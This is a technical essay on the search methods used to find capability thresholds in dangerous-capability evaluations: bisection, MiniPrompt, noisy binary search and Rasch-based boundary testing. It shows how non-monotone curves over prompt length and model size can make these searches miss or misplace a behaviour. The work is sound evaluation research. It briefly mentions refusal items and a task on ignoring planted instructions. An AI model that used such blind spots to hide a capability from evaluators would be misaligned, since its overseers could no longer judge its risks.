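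The first failure after a success always ends the search in this way, because adding five tokens would exceed the last length that passed. MiniPrompt therefore raises the length five tokens at a time until a multiple of five passes, then lowers it one token at a time. It also stops if it reaches one token above the last multiple that failed, without retesting that multiple.

MiniPrompt can skip some short prompt lengths. After failing at 5 tokens, it never tries 1 to 4, and after failing at 10, it never tries 6 to 9. If 15 passes and 14 fails, it never tries 11, 12 or 13. Suppose a 12-token text has working prompts at 7 to 9 tokens and from 14 upwards, but none in between. MiniPrompt would return 14, for a compression ratio of 12/14, or 0.86, although the true ratio is 12/7, or 1.71. Schwarzschild and colleagues would not count a text with a ratio of 0.86 as memorised.

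A success window of five or more lengths always contains a multiple of five. If the first window is that wide, and the optimiser finds a working prompt wherever one exists, MiniPrompt returns the first crossing exactly, whatever the curve does afterwards. Bisection doesn't guarantee this even for a window of 31 lengths. However, the number of tests MiniPrompt needs grows in proportion to the threshold. If the shortest working prompt had 500 tokens, MiniPrompt would need 101 tests and doubling search would need 18. For the short sentences that Schwarzschild and colleagues study, the difference hardly matters.

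This table shows what each search returns when the lengths run from 0 to 64, with the number of tests in brackets:

| Lengths that pass | Bisection | Doubling search | MiniPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–64 | 12 (8) | 12 (8) | 12 (7) |
| 12–15 and 40–64 | 40 (8) | 40 (12) | 12 (7) |
| 12–16 and 40–64 | 40 (8) | 12 (8) | 12 (7) |
| 11–14 and 40–64 | 40 (8) | 40 (12) | 40 (9) |
| 12–15 only | none (2) | none (7) | 12 (7) |

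MiniPrompt does well on this table partly because the first window usually includes 15. It misses if the window moves down by one token, to 11–14. The algorithm also has a small fault at the upper limit. With a maximum of 64, it stops its upward search at 60, so it would not find a behaviour that needs 61 to 64 tokens, and the printed pseudocode would return a prompt that it had never set.

No published dangerous-capability evaluation appears to use strict bisection over prompt length. In the closest recent work on prompts, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares a few fixed lengths, and *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) gradually raises the maximum length.

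*Why is prompting hard?* also gives a reason to distrust failures at long lengths. There are far more long prompts than short ones, so a fixed amount of searching covers a smaller share of them. The paper suggests that earlier findings favouring short prompts may reflect too little searching among the longer ones. This problem can seriously mislead bisection, which tries a fairly long prompt early and relies heavily on the result. If the optimiser stops too soon at 32 tokens, the search discards every shorter length, including any that would have worked. MiniPrompt's growing step budget partly addresses this, though Schwarzschild and colleagues describe their design choices as heuristic.

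### When a test can give the wrong result

Unlike the tests described so far, real tests sometimes give the wrong result, because models often sample their answers at random and optimisers start from random prompts. If each test independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all eight tests in a bisection are right is 0.95⁸, or 66%, so 34% of searches contain at least one error.

An early error can put the answer far from the true threshold. If the curve is monotone with a threshold of 40, and the test at 32 passes by mistake, the search moves down. The next five tests, at 16, 24, 28, 30 and 31, correctly fail, and the search returns 32.

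The simplest remedy is to test each length three times and take the majority result. A majority is wrong if two or three of the tests are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

Testing each of eight lengths three times takes 24 tests, and the chance of at least one wrong majority is 1 − 0.99275⁸, or about 6%. An evaluator who skips the third test whenever the first two agree has the same chance of error but runs about 17 tests on average.

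On a monotone curve, the evaluator can use fewer tests by rechecking only the final *a* and *b*. If *a* really fails and *b* really passes, the answer is correct, even if earlier results were wrong. A wrong answer therefore means that at least one of the final two results is wrong, and retesting both will probably reveal it. If each test has a 5% chance of error, the chance of getting a wrong answer that survives the retest is at most 34% × 5%, or 1.7%, and the whole procedure takes ten tests. When a retest disagrees with the original result, the evaluator has to run more tests to find out which was wrong, and may have to repeat the search.

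A constant 5% error rate is optimistic, however, because errors are more likely near the threshold. If the evaluator wants the shortest prompt that works at least half the time, a single attempt at a length with a 51% success rate is close to a coin toss. *Noisy binary search and its applications* (Karp and Kleinberg, 2007) models this problem with *n* coins whose chances of landing heads are unknown but satisfy *p*₁ ≤ *p*₂ ≤ … ≤ *pₙ*. The task is to find two neighbouring coins for which the range from *pᵢ* to *pᵢ₊₁* includes a value within a tolerance ε of the target rate τ. In one of the paper's applications, the coins are levels of investment, and the aim is to find the smallest that succeeds often enough. For an evaluator, each coin is a prompt length and each toss is one attempt by the model.

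Bisection with repeated tosses solves the problem, but each comparison needs extra tosses to keep errors from adding up over the log₂ *n* steps. Karp and Kleinberg developed algorithms that avoid these extra tosses, using on the order of log *n* / ε² tosses to find a suitable pair with probability at least 3/4. They also proved that no method can use fewer tosses by more than a constant factor.

The constant turned out to be enormous. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, estimate that the better of the two 2007 algorithms beats plain repetition only when *n* exceeds about 10 to the power of 10¹¹. Their own algorithm succeeds with probability 1 − δ, and for large *n* its cost is close to

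log₂ *n* / *C*, where *C* ≈ ε² / (2τ(1 − τ) ln 2) when ε is small

Here *C* is the most information, in bits, that one toss can give about which side of the threshold a coin is on.

The algorithm starts with equal weight on every gap between neighbouring lengths. At a target of one half, it tries a length that splits the weight about evenly, adjusts the weights according to the result, and repeats. With ε at 0.1, a failure at 32 tokens multiplies the weights above it by 1.2 and those below by 0.8, which changes the split from 50–50 to 60–40. Ordinary bisection would change it to 100–0. Because no attempt rules out a length completely, later results can correct an early error. The algorithm finishes by retesting a few of the lengths it tried.

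Gretta and Price also give a lower bound on the average number of tosses that any method needs in the hardest cases, where every coin is exactly ε above or below the target:

(1 − δ) (log₂(*n* − 2) − 1) / *C*

For 65 lengths, a target of 50%, a tolerance of 10 percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 163 attempts. Halving the tolerance to 5 points raises it to about 650. Plain repetition would take roughly 150 attempts at each of eight lengths, or about 1,200. In Gretta and Price's experiments with ε at 0.1, their algorithm needed fewer tosses than plain repetition from about 1,000 coins upwards, and 2.3 times fewer with a billion. Most evaluators will have fewer than 1,000 prompt lengths to choose from, so plain repetition is a reasonable choice for them.

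Both papers assume that the probabilities never decrease from one coin to the next, and extra attempts don't help if the curve breaks this rule. In the 64-token example, a thousand attempts at 32 tokens would confirm that 32 fails, and the search would still move upwards. Gretta and Price's algorithm would concentrate its weight around 40 and put almost none on the crossing at 12. Repetition also doesn't correct errors that recur on every attempt, such as those caused by running an optimiser for too few steps.

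### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

A noisy search makes many of its attempts close to the threshold, where the results are hardest to predict. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) look for such cases deliberately. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, searches for test items that a model passes about half the time and uses them to place the model on a scale of ability, so it returns a level of difficulty rather than a smallest setting.

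The scale comes from the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. If a model has ability θ and an item has difficulty β,

Pr(pass) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − β))

A model passes an item half the time when its ability, θ, equals the item's difficulty, and 95% of the time when θ is 3 units higher. The information one attempt gives about θ is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of passing. That is 0.25 for an item with even odds and less than 0.05 for one the model passes 95% of the time, so evaluators learn about five times as much from the first.

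The method builds each item from a plain request and up to three "skills" that make it harder, such as a role-play frame, a length limit or a persuasive rebuttal. The reward for an item is 1 − 2|*p̂* − 0.5|, where *p̂* is the share of attempts the model passes. With 40 attempts, the reward is 1 for 20 passes, 0.5 for 30 and 0 for 40. The search favours requests and skills that have had high rewards. It tends to add skills after easy items and remove them after hard ones, much as MiniPrompt adjusts prompt length, but it draws the number of skills at random, so it keeps trying other numbers.

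Wang and colleagues calibrated the scale on nine open models in four categories: refusing harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, following instructions with constraints, and resisting pressure to agree with the user. Every model attempted every item 40 times. Stronger models received harder items, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.97 across the categories.

The fit for individual models was looser. The Rasch model's predicted pass rates typically differed from the observed ones by 0.14 to 0.34, while chance alone would account for about 0.08. For one model, a small Llama trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, the search chose harmful-request items because the odds of passing them seemed close to even, but the fitted scale predicted an average pass rate of 83%. The Rasch model also makes its own monotonicity assumption, that a model with higher ability does better on every item in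 the category, so a stronger model that fails items weaker ones pass doesn't fit on the scale.

Wang and colleagues also tried a quick procedure for new models, which chooses each calibrated item based on the results so far. For resistance to pressure, it estimated Phi-4-reasoning-plus's ability at 1.78, within the range of the nine reference models. The full set of calibrated items gave 3.13, above the range's upper limit of 2.18. The method creates new, harder items when a model falls outside the reference range, but someone using only the quick estimate would not have known that this model needed them.

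## When a longer prompt does worse

Bisection over prompt length is safe if a longer prompt never does worse than a shorter one. A short argument seems to show that this must be so:

1. Every prompt of at most *n* tokens is also a prompt of at most *n* + 1 tokens.
2. The best result achievable with at most *n* + 1 tokens therefore can't be worse than the best achievable with at most *n*.
3. Performance is therefore monotone in prompt length, and bisection is safe.

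The first two steps are correct. Raising the limit adds prompts to the set and removes none, so the best prompt can't get worse. The conclusion doesn't follow, because evaluators test prompts of exactly *n* tokens and use whichever one their optimiser happened to find.

Let *A*(*n*) be the lowest loss that any prompt of at most *n* tokens can reach, *E*(*n*) the lowest that any prompt of exactly *n* tokens can reach, and *L*(*n*), as before, the loss of the prompt that the evaluator actually found. On the same test,

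*A*(*n*) ≤ *E*(*n*) ≤ *L*(*n*)

The argument proves that *A* never rises as *n* grows, but it proves nothing about *E* or *L*, and bisection searches along *L*.

### Exact lengths

*E* would also be monotone if there were a neutral token that an evaluator could add to any prompt without changing the model's behaviour. Ordinary tokens are not neutral, because each one takes a share of the model's attention. A tuned vector might come close, but the optimiser has to find it. In Nordby's control task, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model had a loss of 2.64 on text from its own training data with no prompt, and 2.66 with soft prompts of 1, 4, 16 and 64 tokens. Neutral vectors would have kept the loss at 2.64. Nordby suspects that incomplete training caused the small increase.

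*Why is prompting hard?* shows by example that *E* can get worse even when the search is perfect. The paper studies small predictors of coin flips, for which every prompt up to a given length can be tried. One predictor assumes that each sequence comes from one of two equally likely coins, which land heads 20% and 70% of the time. The task is to make its predictions match a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A prompt is a series of flips that changes the weight the predictor gives each coin.

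Each head in the prompt multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% coin over the 20% coin by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. If the resulting probability of the 70% coin is *w*, the predicted chance of heads on the next flip is 0.2 + 0.5*w*.

| Prompt length | Best prompt of exactly this length | Predicted chance of heads | Best prediction with at most this length |
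|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 1 | H | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| 2 | HH | 66.2% | 58.9% |
| 3 | HHT | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| 4 | HHHT | 67.1% | 61.1% |
| 5 | HHHTT | 62.9% | 61.1% |

No two-flip prompt does as well as a single head, because two heads overshoot the target, while one head and one tail fall well short of it. Suppose a prediction passes if it is within 5 percentage points of 60%. Lengths 1, 3 and 5 pass, and lengths 0, 2 and 4 fail. Bisection tests lengths 0, 5, 2 and 3 and returns 3, although one flip is enough.

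Each position in a real prompt can hold any of thousands of tokens, rather than the two options in the coin example, so it is usually easier to find a longer prompt that fits the task closely. The coin example shows that the best result at an exact length can get worse as the length increases, but not how often this happens in language models.

### Three causes of a falling curve

When a measured curve falls, the extra tokens may be making the model perform worse, as they do in the coin example. *Why is prompting hard?* describes how this could happen with ordinary text. For example, a long prompt meant to draw out positive film reviews may mention the animation quality, which makes it a poor fit for reviews of films that aren't animated.

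The optimiser may also have missed a good long prompt. A longer soft prompt has more numbers to tune and may need more training steps or a different learning rate. The optimiser can also fit the training examples so closely that the prompt does badly on new ones.

The difference may also be noise. Tuning usually involves random choices, such as the starting values or the order of the training examples, so two runs at the same prompt length can end with different losses. A small test set adds more chance error.

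Three experiments help to tell these causes apart:

| Experiment | If the extra tokens hurt the model | If the optimiser failed at the greater length | If the difference is noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train both prompts for longer | The gap remains | The gap usually shrinks or reverses | The gap may move either way |
| Repeat both with several random seeds | The longer prompt does worse on average | The longer prompt does worse on average | The average gap is close to zero |
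| Start the longer prompt from the shorter one | The longer prompt still ends up worse | The longer prompt catches up or overtakes | The two end up about equal |

Repeating the runs identifies noise but can't separate the other two causes, because an optimiser can fail in the same way every time. Starting from the shorter prompt is more informative. To compare 16 tokens with 64, the evaluator takes the tuned 16-token prompt, adds 48 new vectors and measures the loss before further tuning. A jump in the loss shows that the new vectors do harm at their starting values. If tuning then brings the loss down to the 16-token level or below, a good 64-token prompt exists and the original run missed it.

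The result is harder to interpret if the longer prompt never catches up, because the extra tokens may be harmful or the optimiser may be stuck. Finding one good long prompt proves that the optimiser had failed, but ruling out such a prompt requires a mathematical proof or an exhaustive search like the one in the coin experiments.

### Falling curves in Nordby's data

Several of Nordby's loss curves rise as the soft prompt gets longer. In his pathfinding task, the model reads an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles and has to write the moves that lead from one square to another. In the token-skipping task, it has to skip over one or more tokens and predict a later one. These are the four curves that get worse, all on held-out data:

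| Soft-prompt tokens | Pathfinding, 160 million parameters | Pathfinding, 410 million | Skip distance 1, 160 million | Skip distance 2, 160 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.80 | 3.69 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 8.37 | 9.01 |
| 4 | 0.673 | 0.635 | 7.70 | 8.53 |
| 16 | 0.593 | 0.544 | 7.56 | 8.97 |
| 64 | 0.611 | 0.588 | 8.31 | 8.45 |

At skip distance 1, the 64-token prompt did worse than the 4-token prompt and only slightly better than the 1-token prompt. The pathfinding differences are smaller but could still mislead a search. If an evaluator required a loss of 0.6 or less from the 160-million-parameter model, 16 tokens would pass and 64 would fail, so bisection over lengths from 0 to 64 could not start. At skip distance 2, a required loss of 8.6 creates a success window among the tested lengths, since 4 tokens pass, 16 fail and 64 pass.

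Nordby attributes the longer prompt's worse results to stopping training too early, after 2,048 steps on pathfinding and 1,536 on token skipping. He considers it unlikely that 64 tokens were enough to overfit the pathfinding task, and thinks the longer prompt might eventually have reached a loss similar to the shorter one's.

This explanation is plausible for pathfinding, where the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, kept improving up to 64 tokens and only the two larger ones got worse. It fits the token-skipping results less well. At skip distance 1, the 410-million-parameter model had the same number of training steps as the 160-million one, yet its loss fell from 5.98 at 16 tokens to 5.81 at 64. If longer prompts on larger models needed more training, the largest model should have done worse too. An unlucky run on the middle model is at least as good an explanation. Nordby reports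 one loss for each setting, with no longer run or repeat with another seed, so the cause is unclear.

### The vision-language sweep of September 2026

The largest falls come from *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which tunes a soft prompt on very few labelled images to help a model that processes both images and text find objects in specialised pictures, such as aerial photographs and sports scenes. The paper tests prompt lengths of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 tokens on nine datasets, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. It measures mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the model draws accurate boxes around the right objects.

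On a dataset of lacrosse scenes, the score rises from 14.2 with no soft prompt to 24.3 with one token. With 8 tokens it falls to less than half of that peak, below the score with no soft prompt. On wb-prova, a plant-and-animal dataset, the model scores 27.6 with no soft prompt and 5.9 with 8 tokens. The paper therefore recommends including length 0 in every sweep to check that tuning has not made the model worse.

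On aerial pictures of airports, whether a longer soft prompt helps or hurts depends on where it is placed. When it comes after the image and before the text, the score is flat up to 3 tokens and then declines. When it comes after the text and before the image, the score keeps rising and reaches 12.1 at 8 tokens, compared with 4.4 with no soft prompt. An evaluator who tried only the first arrangement might have wrongly concluded that 8 tokens are too many for this model and dataset in general.

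These are single runs, and the paper reports that scores vary by 20–28% between seeds. The falls on the lacrosse and wb-prova datasets are much larger than that, but a single run can fail completely. In a comparison of prompt positions on wb-prova, one arrangement scored 0.0 while the other five scored between 22.3 and 28.8. The 5.9 might be a similar failure, and a few more seeds at 8 tokens would show whether it is. Smaller falls could be seed variation. On a separate test with rare everyday objects, the score fell 19%, from 25.7 with one token to 20.7 with three.

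The optimiser is also a likely cause. With the prompt's length and position held fixed, the lacrosse score was 24.1 when tuning started from the vector for a blank space and 6.6 when it started from words describing the task. A poor starting point can therefore worsen the result as much as a poor choice of length.

Also, the optimiser reduces the loss, but the evaluator judges the model by how well it finds objects. Starting from the average of all the vocabulary's vectors gave the lowest loss on every dataset, but the best or joint-best detection score on only two. A longer prompt could therefore reduce the loss and still worsen the detection score.

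*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* reports a case where tuning a soft prompt for longer made performance worse. The model controlled a simulated kitchen robot, which opened a drawer in 30.0% of attempts without a soft prompt. With one, it succeeded in 45.0% of attempts after 750 tuning steps but only 21.7% after 2,000, even though the model had learned to fit the ten demonstrations closely. Each figure comes from 60 attempts, and the stopping point was chosen through a small search, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

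An evaluator who trains a long prompt for longer and sees it get worse can't conclude that the extra tokens caused the decline. She needs to record both the training loss and the held-out score during training. If the training loss is still falling and the held-out score is improving, the prompt needs more steps. If the training loss is low and the held-out score has started to drop, the prompt has probably overfitted, and she should compare the best point in each run instead of the last.

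### Longer written prompts

A fall also appears with prompts made of ordinary words. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization*, tested prompts of four lengths on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Prompt length (tokens) | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 362 | 89.62% |
| 500 | 83.50% |
| 653 | 80.55% |
| 1,260 | 76.47% |

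Chance error in the test is unlikely to explain a 13-point drop. If each score is based on the 1,319 test problems used elsewhere in the paper, its standard error is only about 1 point.

Liu and colleagues take the result as evidence that smaller models need concise prompts. But they don't describe how they made the four prompts. If the wording changed along with the length, the 1,260-token prompt may have done worse because it contained bad instructions. A cleaner experiment would add irrelevant text to the 362-token prompt until it reached 1,260 tokens. If accuracy still dropped to about 76%, length would be a much more convincing explanation.

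The same model solved 82.81% of the problems when the prompt was only "Let's think step by step", so accuracy rose and then fell as the prompt got longer. With a pass mark of 85%, only the 362-token prompt passes. The shortest and longest prompts both fail, so bisection would not start here either.

*Why is prompting hard?* suggests that longer prompts can also appear to do worse because too few of them were searched. In the coin experiments, there are 1,024 possible prompts of 10 flips and 32,768 of 15. Testing 1,000 different prompts at each length would cover 98% of the shorter ones and 3% of the longer ones. As the researchers raised the maximum length in their exhaustive searches, the best prompt never got shorter, but its length sometimes stayed the same for a while and then jumped, so someone who stopped just before a jump would think that short prompts were best.

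A search can succeed even when it covers only a small share of the possible prompts, because the number of good prompts may also grow with length. If 1% of prompts work at both lengths, 1,000 random draws are about equally likely to find one at either length. Low coverage explains a longer prompt's worse result only if good prompts become a smaller share of the total or harder for the optimiser to reach.

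The paper's experiments on real language models don't settle the matter. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write many prompts of different lengths for predicting whether film reviews were positive or negative, then compared how well the prompts worked on two other models, GPT-2 and Gemma-3. The best prompts tended to be very short. But the candidates were only a sample of the possible prompts, so the same objection about searching applies. Noise also made the comparison harder. With 250 reviews, the researchers rarely identified the best candidate, and they needed about 1,700 to identify it half the time.

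### The running best

One way to obtain a monotone curve is to keep the best result over all lengths tried so far:

*R*(*n*) = min { *L*(*m*) : *m* ≤ *n* }

When higher scores are better, the running best is the maximum instead of the minimum. It can't get worse as prompts get longer, because each new length adds a candidate without removing any. For Nordby's 160-million-parameter model at skip distance 1, the running best over his five lengths is 11.5, 8.37, 7.70, 7.56 and 7.56. The 64-token prompt gives 8.31, but the running best stays at 7.56 because the 16-token prompt is still available.

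The running best is also more useful than the loss at an exact length. A user who can type 64 tokens can also type 16, so an evaluator who wants to know what such a user could achieve should count the shorter prompts. The running best *R*(*n*) still depends on the optimiser and may lie well above the true optimum *A*(*n*).

Bisection on the running best would be safe, but it would save no tests, because calculating *R*(64) already requires testing all 65 lengths from 0 to 64. The evaluator can use fewer tests by starting with the shortest prompt and going up one token at a time until something passes. If a behaviour appears at 12–15 tokens and again from 40 upwards, this scan returns 12 after 13 tests, while ordinary bisection returns 40 after eight. If nothing passes, the scan has to test every length.

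Skipping lengths saves compute but brings back the risk of missing a behaviour. A running best over 0, 1, 4, 16 and 64 tokens is monotone, yet it would miss a behaviour that appears only with 12 to 15 tokens. Starting each prompt from the previous one can reduce the compute each test needs, but it doesn't reduce how many lengths the evaluator must try.

Noise is also a problem, because the running best keeps every lucky result. Suppose a behaviour is absent at all 65 lengths, and each test independently has a 5% chance of passing by mistake. The chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95⁶⁵, or about 96%. The curve would then show a threshold where none exists and still look monotone.

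*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* shows how misleading the best of many results can be. The paper repeated its method on Gemma-4-12B, choosing the soft prompt's length, position and training settings by their scores on a few images held back from tuning. Averaged over eight datasets, the chosen prompts beat the model without a soft prompt by 11.0 points on those images, but by only 0.8 points on the full test set. On three of the eight datasets, they did worse than no soft prompt. Before reporting a winning prompt's length, an evaluator should therefore retest the prompt on examples not used to choose it.

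## When a larger model does worse

A larger model can do worse than a smaller one, so a search for the smallest capable model runs the same risk as a search over prompt lengths. The cause is harder to find than with prompts, because models of different sizes come from separate training runs.

### Thresholds in model size

A threshold in model size is the smallest model in a family that reaches the pass mark. The evaluator can only test the sizes that the developer has trained. If a model with 8 billion parameters (8B) fails and the next size up, 14B, passes, the evaluator can't tell whether a 10B model would have passed. Bisection also saves little when a family has few sizes. With six sizes, bisection can take five tests, and a full sweep takes six.

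Models of different sizes in a family usually differ in more than their number of parameters. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, studied vision-language models, which process images as well as text. In the InternVL3.5 family, the part that processes images has 0.3 billion parameters in most of the models and 5.5 billion in the two largest. Training data and later fine-tuning can also vary between sizes. If a larger model scores lower than a smaller one, the additional parameters therefore aren't necessarily the cause.

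Even the order of the sizes can be ambiguous. Some models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses 3 billion at a time, so it ranks above the 8B model by total parameters and below it by active ones. This changes the threshold on a task called Jigsaw, in which the model has to choose which of two pictures is the missing piece of an image. The accuracies below follow from the scores and gaps that Saxena and colleagues report:

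| Qwen3-VL model | Active parameters | Jigsaw accuracy | Result at a pass mark of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 2 billion | 64.7% | fail |
| 4B | 4 billion | 84.0% | pass |
| 8B | 8 billion | 71.3% | pass |
| 30B-A3B | 3 billion | 60.0% | fail |
| 32B | 32 billion | 62.0% | fail |
| 235B-A22B | 22 billion | 70.7% | pass |

When the models are sorted by total parameters, the first crossing is at 4B and the stable threshold is at 235B. When they are sorted by active parameters, the 32B model comes last and fails, so there is no stable threshold and bisection can't start.

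Jigsaw has 150 questions. The 8B model passed by two questions and the 235B model by one. When Saxena and colleagues repeated the test on different hardware, the 4B model dropped to 80.7% and the 30B-A3B model rose to 64.0%. A shift of that size could easily make the 8B or 235B model fail, but not the 4B model.

### Inverse, U-shaped and inverted-U scaling

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse. Of 99 submissions, 11 won a prize. The tasks were easy for people, who agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time. In one, the model had to repeat a sentence containing a mistake, such as a misspelt word. Small models usually copied the mistake as instructed, but larger ones more often corrected it.

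McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes. Larger models may rely more on text they have memorised than on the instructions in the prompt, which would explain the corrected misspellings. They may also imitate bad reasoning in their training data, mistake an easier task for the real one, or learn the wrong lesson from the examples in the prompt.

The largest model in the contest had 280 billion parameters. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as the contest's largest model. Performance kept falling on four tasks, rose on one, and fell and then recovered on the other six, which is called U-shaped scaling. McKenzie and colleagues found the opposite pattern, inverted-U scaling, on a task in which the model has to ignore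 an instruction planted in its input.

Wei and colleagues speculate that the U shape arises when medium-sized models do an easier task instead of the intended one. For example, one contest task adds "not" to ordinary questions. A small model can't answer either version, so it guesses. A medium-sized model may answer as if the "not" weren't there and score worse than guessing. A large model may take the "not" into account and answer correctly.

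The evidence for these shapes is thin because PaLM came in only four sizes (1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters), and the smallest was trained on only 40 billion tokens. The recovery was also often incomplete. On many of the U-shaped tasks, the largest model did about as well as the smallest or worse, so if the smallest missed a pass mark, the largest could miss it too.

The shape of the curve determines what a search can find. Suppose a family has three sizes, and the evaluator starts with the largest and works down until one fails:

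| Scaling | Small | Medium | Large | First crossing | Stable threshold | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | fail | pass | pass | medium | medium | medium |
| Inverse | pass | fail | fail | small | none | none |
| U-shaped | pass | fail | pass | small | large | large |
| Inverted-U | fail | pass | fail | medium | none | none |

Larger Qwen3-VL models scored lower on CountBench, a test of counting objects in pictures. The 2B model scored 88.4%, the 4B model 84.9% and the 8B model 80.5%, according to the developer's report, which Saxena and colleagues cite. With a pass mark of 85%, a search that starts with the largest of these three models would end when the 8B model failed, and the recorded result would be that no model is capable. A sweep would take two more tests, both on smaller models, and would show that the 2B model passes.

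The 4B model scores only 0.1 points below the threshold and might pass on another run, but the 2B and 8B models' scores differ by almost 8 points. If counting were a dangerous capability, a developer who trusted the search could release the 2B model without safeguards.

### How often larger vision-language models do worse

The contest looked for tasks on which larger models do badly, so it can't show how common such tasks are. Saxena and colleagues instead used eight standard benchmarks, which they divided into subtasks by subject or skill. They tested 19 models from four families on 29,386 questions each. For every pair of models in a family, they counted the questions on which the two models disagreed:

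Net = (questions only the smaller model got right) − (questions only the larger model got right)

Dividing Net by the number of questions gives the difference in accuracy. On Jigsaw, which has 150 questions, Qwen3-VL 4B was right and 30B-A3B wrong on 45, and the reverse was true on 9. Net is therefore 36, a difference of 24 percentage points. Saxena and colleagues recorded a case of inverse scaling whenever Net was at least 5 on a subtask with at least 20 questions.

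| Family | Sizes | Cases among all pairs | Cases between smallest and largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 6 | 122 of 3,330 (3.7%) | 4 of 222 |
| InternVL3.5 | 8 | 207 of 6,216 (3.3%) | 0 of 222 |
| Gemma 3 | 3 | 26 of 666 (3.9%) | 5 of 222 |
| Molmo 2 | 2 | 20 of 222 (9.0%) | not counted |
| All | 19 | 375 of 10,434 (3.6%) | 9 of 666 (1.4%) |

The larger model was ahead in about three-quarters of all comparisons. The figure of 9 in 666 leaves out Molmo 2, which has only one pair of sizes, 4B and 8B. Including it would raise the figure to 29 in 888, or 3.3%. However, a twofold difference in size is hardly comparable to the gap between InternVL's 1B and 241B models, where there were no cases.

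A rate of 3.6% per pair understates the problem for a search, which depends on a whole response curve. Four families and 222 eligible subtasks make 888 curves, and 171 of them, or 19%, contain at least one case. Not all of these would mislead a search, because a fall matters only if it takes the score below the pass mark.

Saxena and colleagues also report that 87% of curves are "non-monotonic", meaning they go both up and down. This percentage covers only the 171 curves that contain a case, so it does not measure how often curves fall overall. Nearly all the remaining 13% come from Molmo 2, which has only two sizes, so its curves cannot change direction.

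Some of the 375 cases are probably due to chance. If two models are equally good, each question on which they disagree is like a coin toss, so the probability of a given Net depends on the number of such questions. If there are 5, the smaller model wins all of them, for a Net of 5, with a probability of 1/32, or about 3%. On a surveying subtask, Qwen3-VL 4B beat 30B-A3B by 54 questions to 49, which is also a Net of 5, but a lead at least that large would occur by chance about 35% of the time.

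Only 35.5% of the 375 cases have a probability below 5% on this test, and even that figure is too high because Saxena and colleagues chose the cases from the same results. After correction for the number of comparisons, 16 cases remain. By the same standard, the larger model is ahead in 2,478 comparisons. Repeating six of the strongest cases on different hardware changed Net by up to 11. Almost half of the 375 cases have a Net of only 5 to 7, so a second run might not reproduce many of them.

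One of the paper's most striking examples looks doubtful because it comes from a subtask with only 29 questions. On this university-level engineering subtask, mechanics of materials, InternVL's accuracy is 27.6% at 1B, rises unevenly to 62.1% at 38B and drops back to 27.6% at 241B. The benchmark's larger test set has 364 questions on the same subject, and on those no InternVL model scored 5 or more percentage points below a smaller one.

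There is better evidence that some subtasks favour smaller models. Thirteen subtasks produced cases in at least three of the four families, and one, which involves comparing views of the same scene, produced them in all four. If each family's affected subtasks were chosen at random, only about four would appear in three or more families. That estimate is a little low because a Net of 5 is easier to reach on a subtask with many questions, but 13 is still well above it.

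Differences in design explain only part of the pattern. Without the mixture-of-experts models, 193 of the 375 cases remain. 271 of the 375 are between models with the same type of image-processing component, including every case in Gemma 3, whose three sizes all use the same component. The order of the models does affect the count. When the larger model must have at least twice as many active parameters, the rate falls to 2.9%, compared with 6.1% for the comparisons this rule excludes.

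### Training runs that succeed or fail

Saxena and colleagues had one trained model of each size. Retraining a model with a different random seed might have produced different scores. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues measured this variation by training hundreds of small models.

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to count from one number to another. The training sequences had up to 30 numbers and the test sequences had 60. They trained each model size with 250 seeds. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some runs learning to count well beyond the training length and others failing.

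As the networks got wider, average accuracy fell and then recovered. But among successful runs, those with at least 50% accuracy, the average rose steadily. The overall average dipped because a smaller share of runs succeeded at intermediate widths.

If *p* is the share of successful runs, *s* their average score and *u* the average score of the failed runs, then

average score = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *u*

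These invented numbers show how *s* can rise while the average falls:

| Size | Successful runs | Average of successful runs | Average of failed runs | Average of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 80 | 10 | 66 |
| Medium | 50% | 85 | 10 | 47.5 |
| Large | 90% | 90 | 10 | 82 |

Suppose an evaluator has one run of each size, and that successful runs always reach her pass mark while failed runs always miss it. The small model has a 20% chance of failing, which would put the first crossing too high. The chance that the small model passes and the medium one fails is 40%, and that result would look like inverse or U-shaped scaling. All three pass only 36% of the time.

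Her results are still correct for the three models she tested, and they may be all she needs if those are the models the developer plans to release. They are less reliable for predicting what another model of the same size will do. A developer who finds that a 30B model lacks a capability could train a second 30B model that has it.

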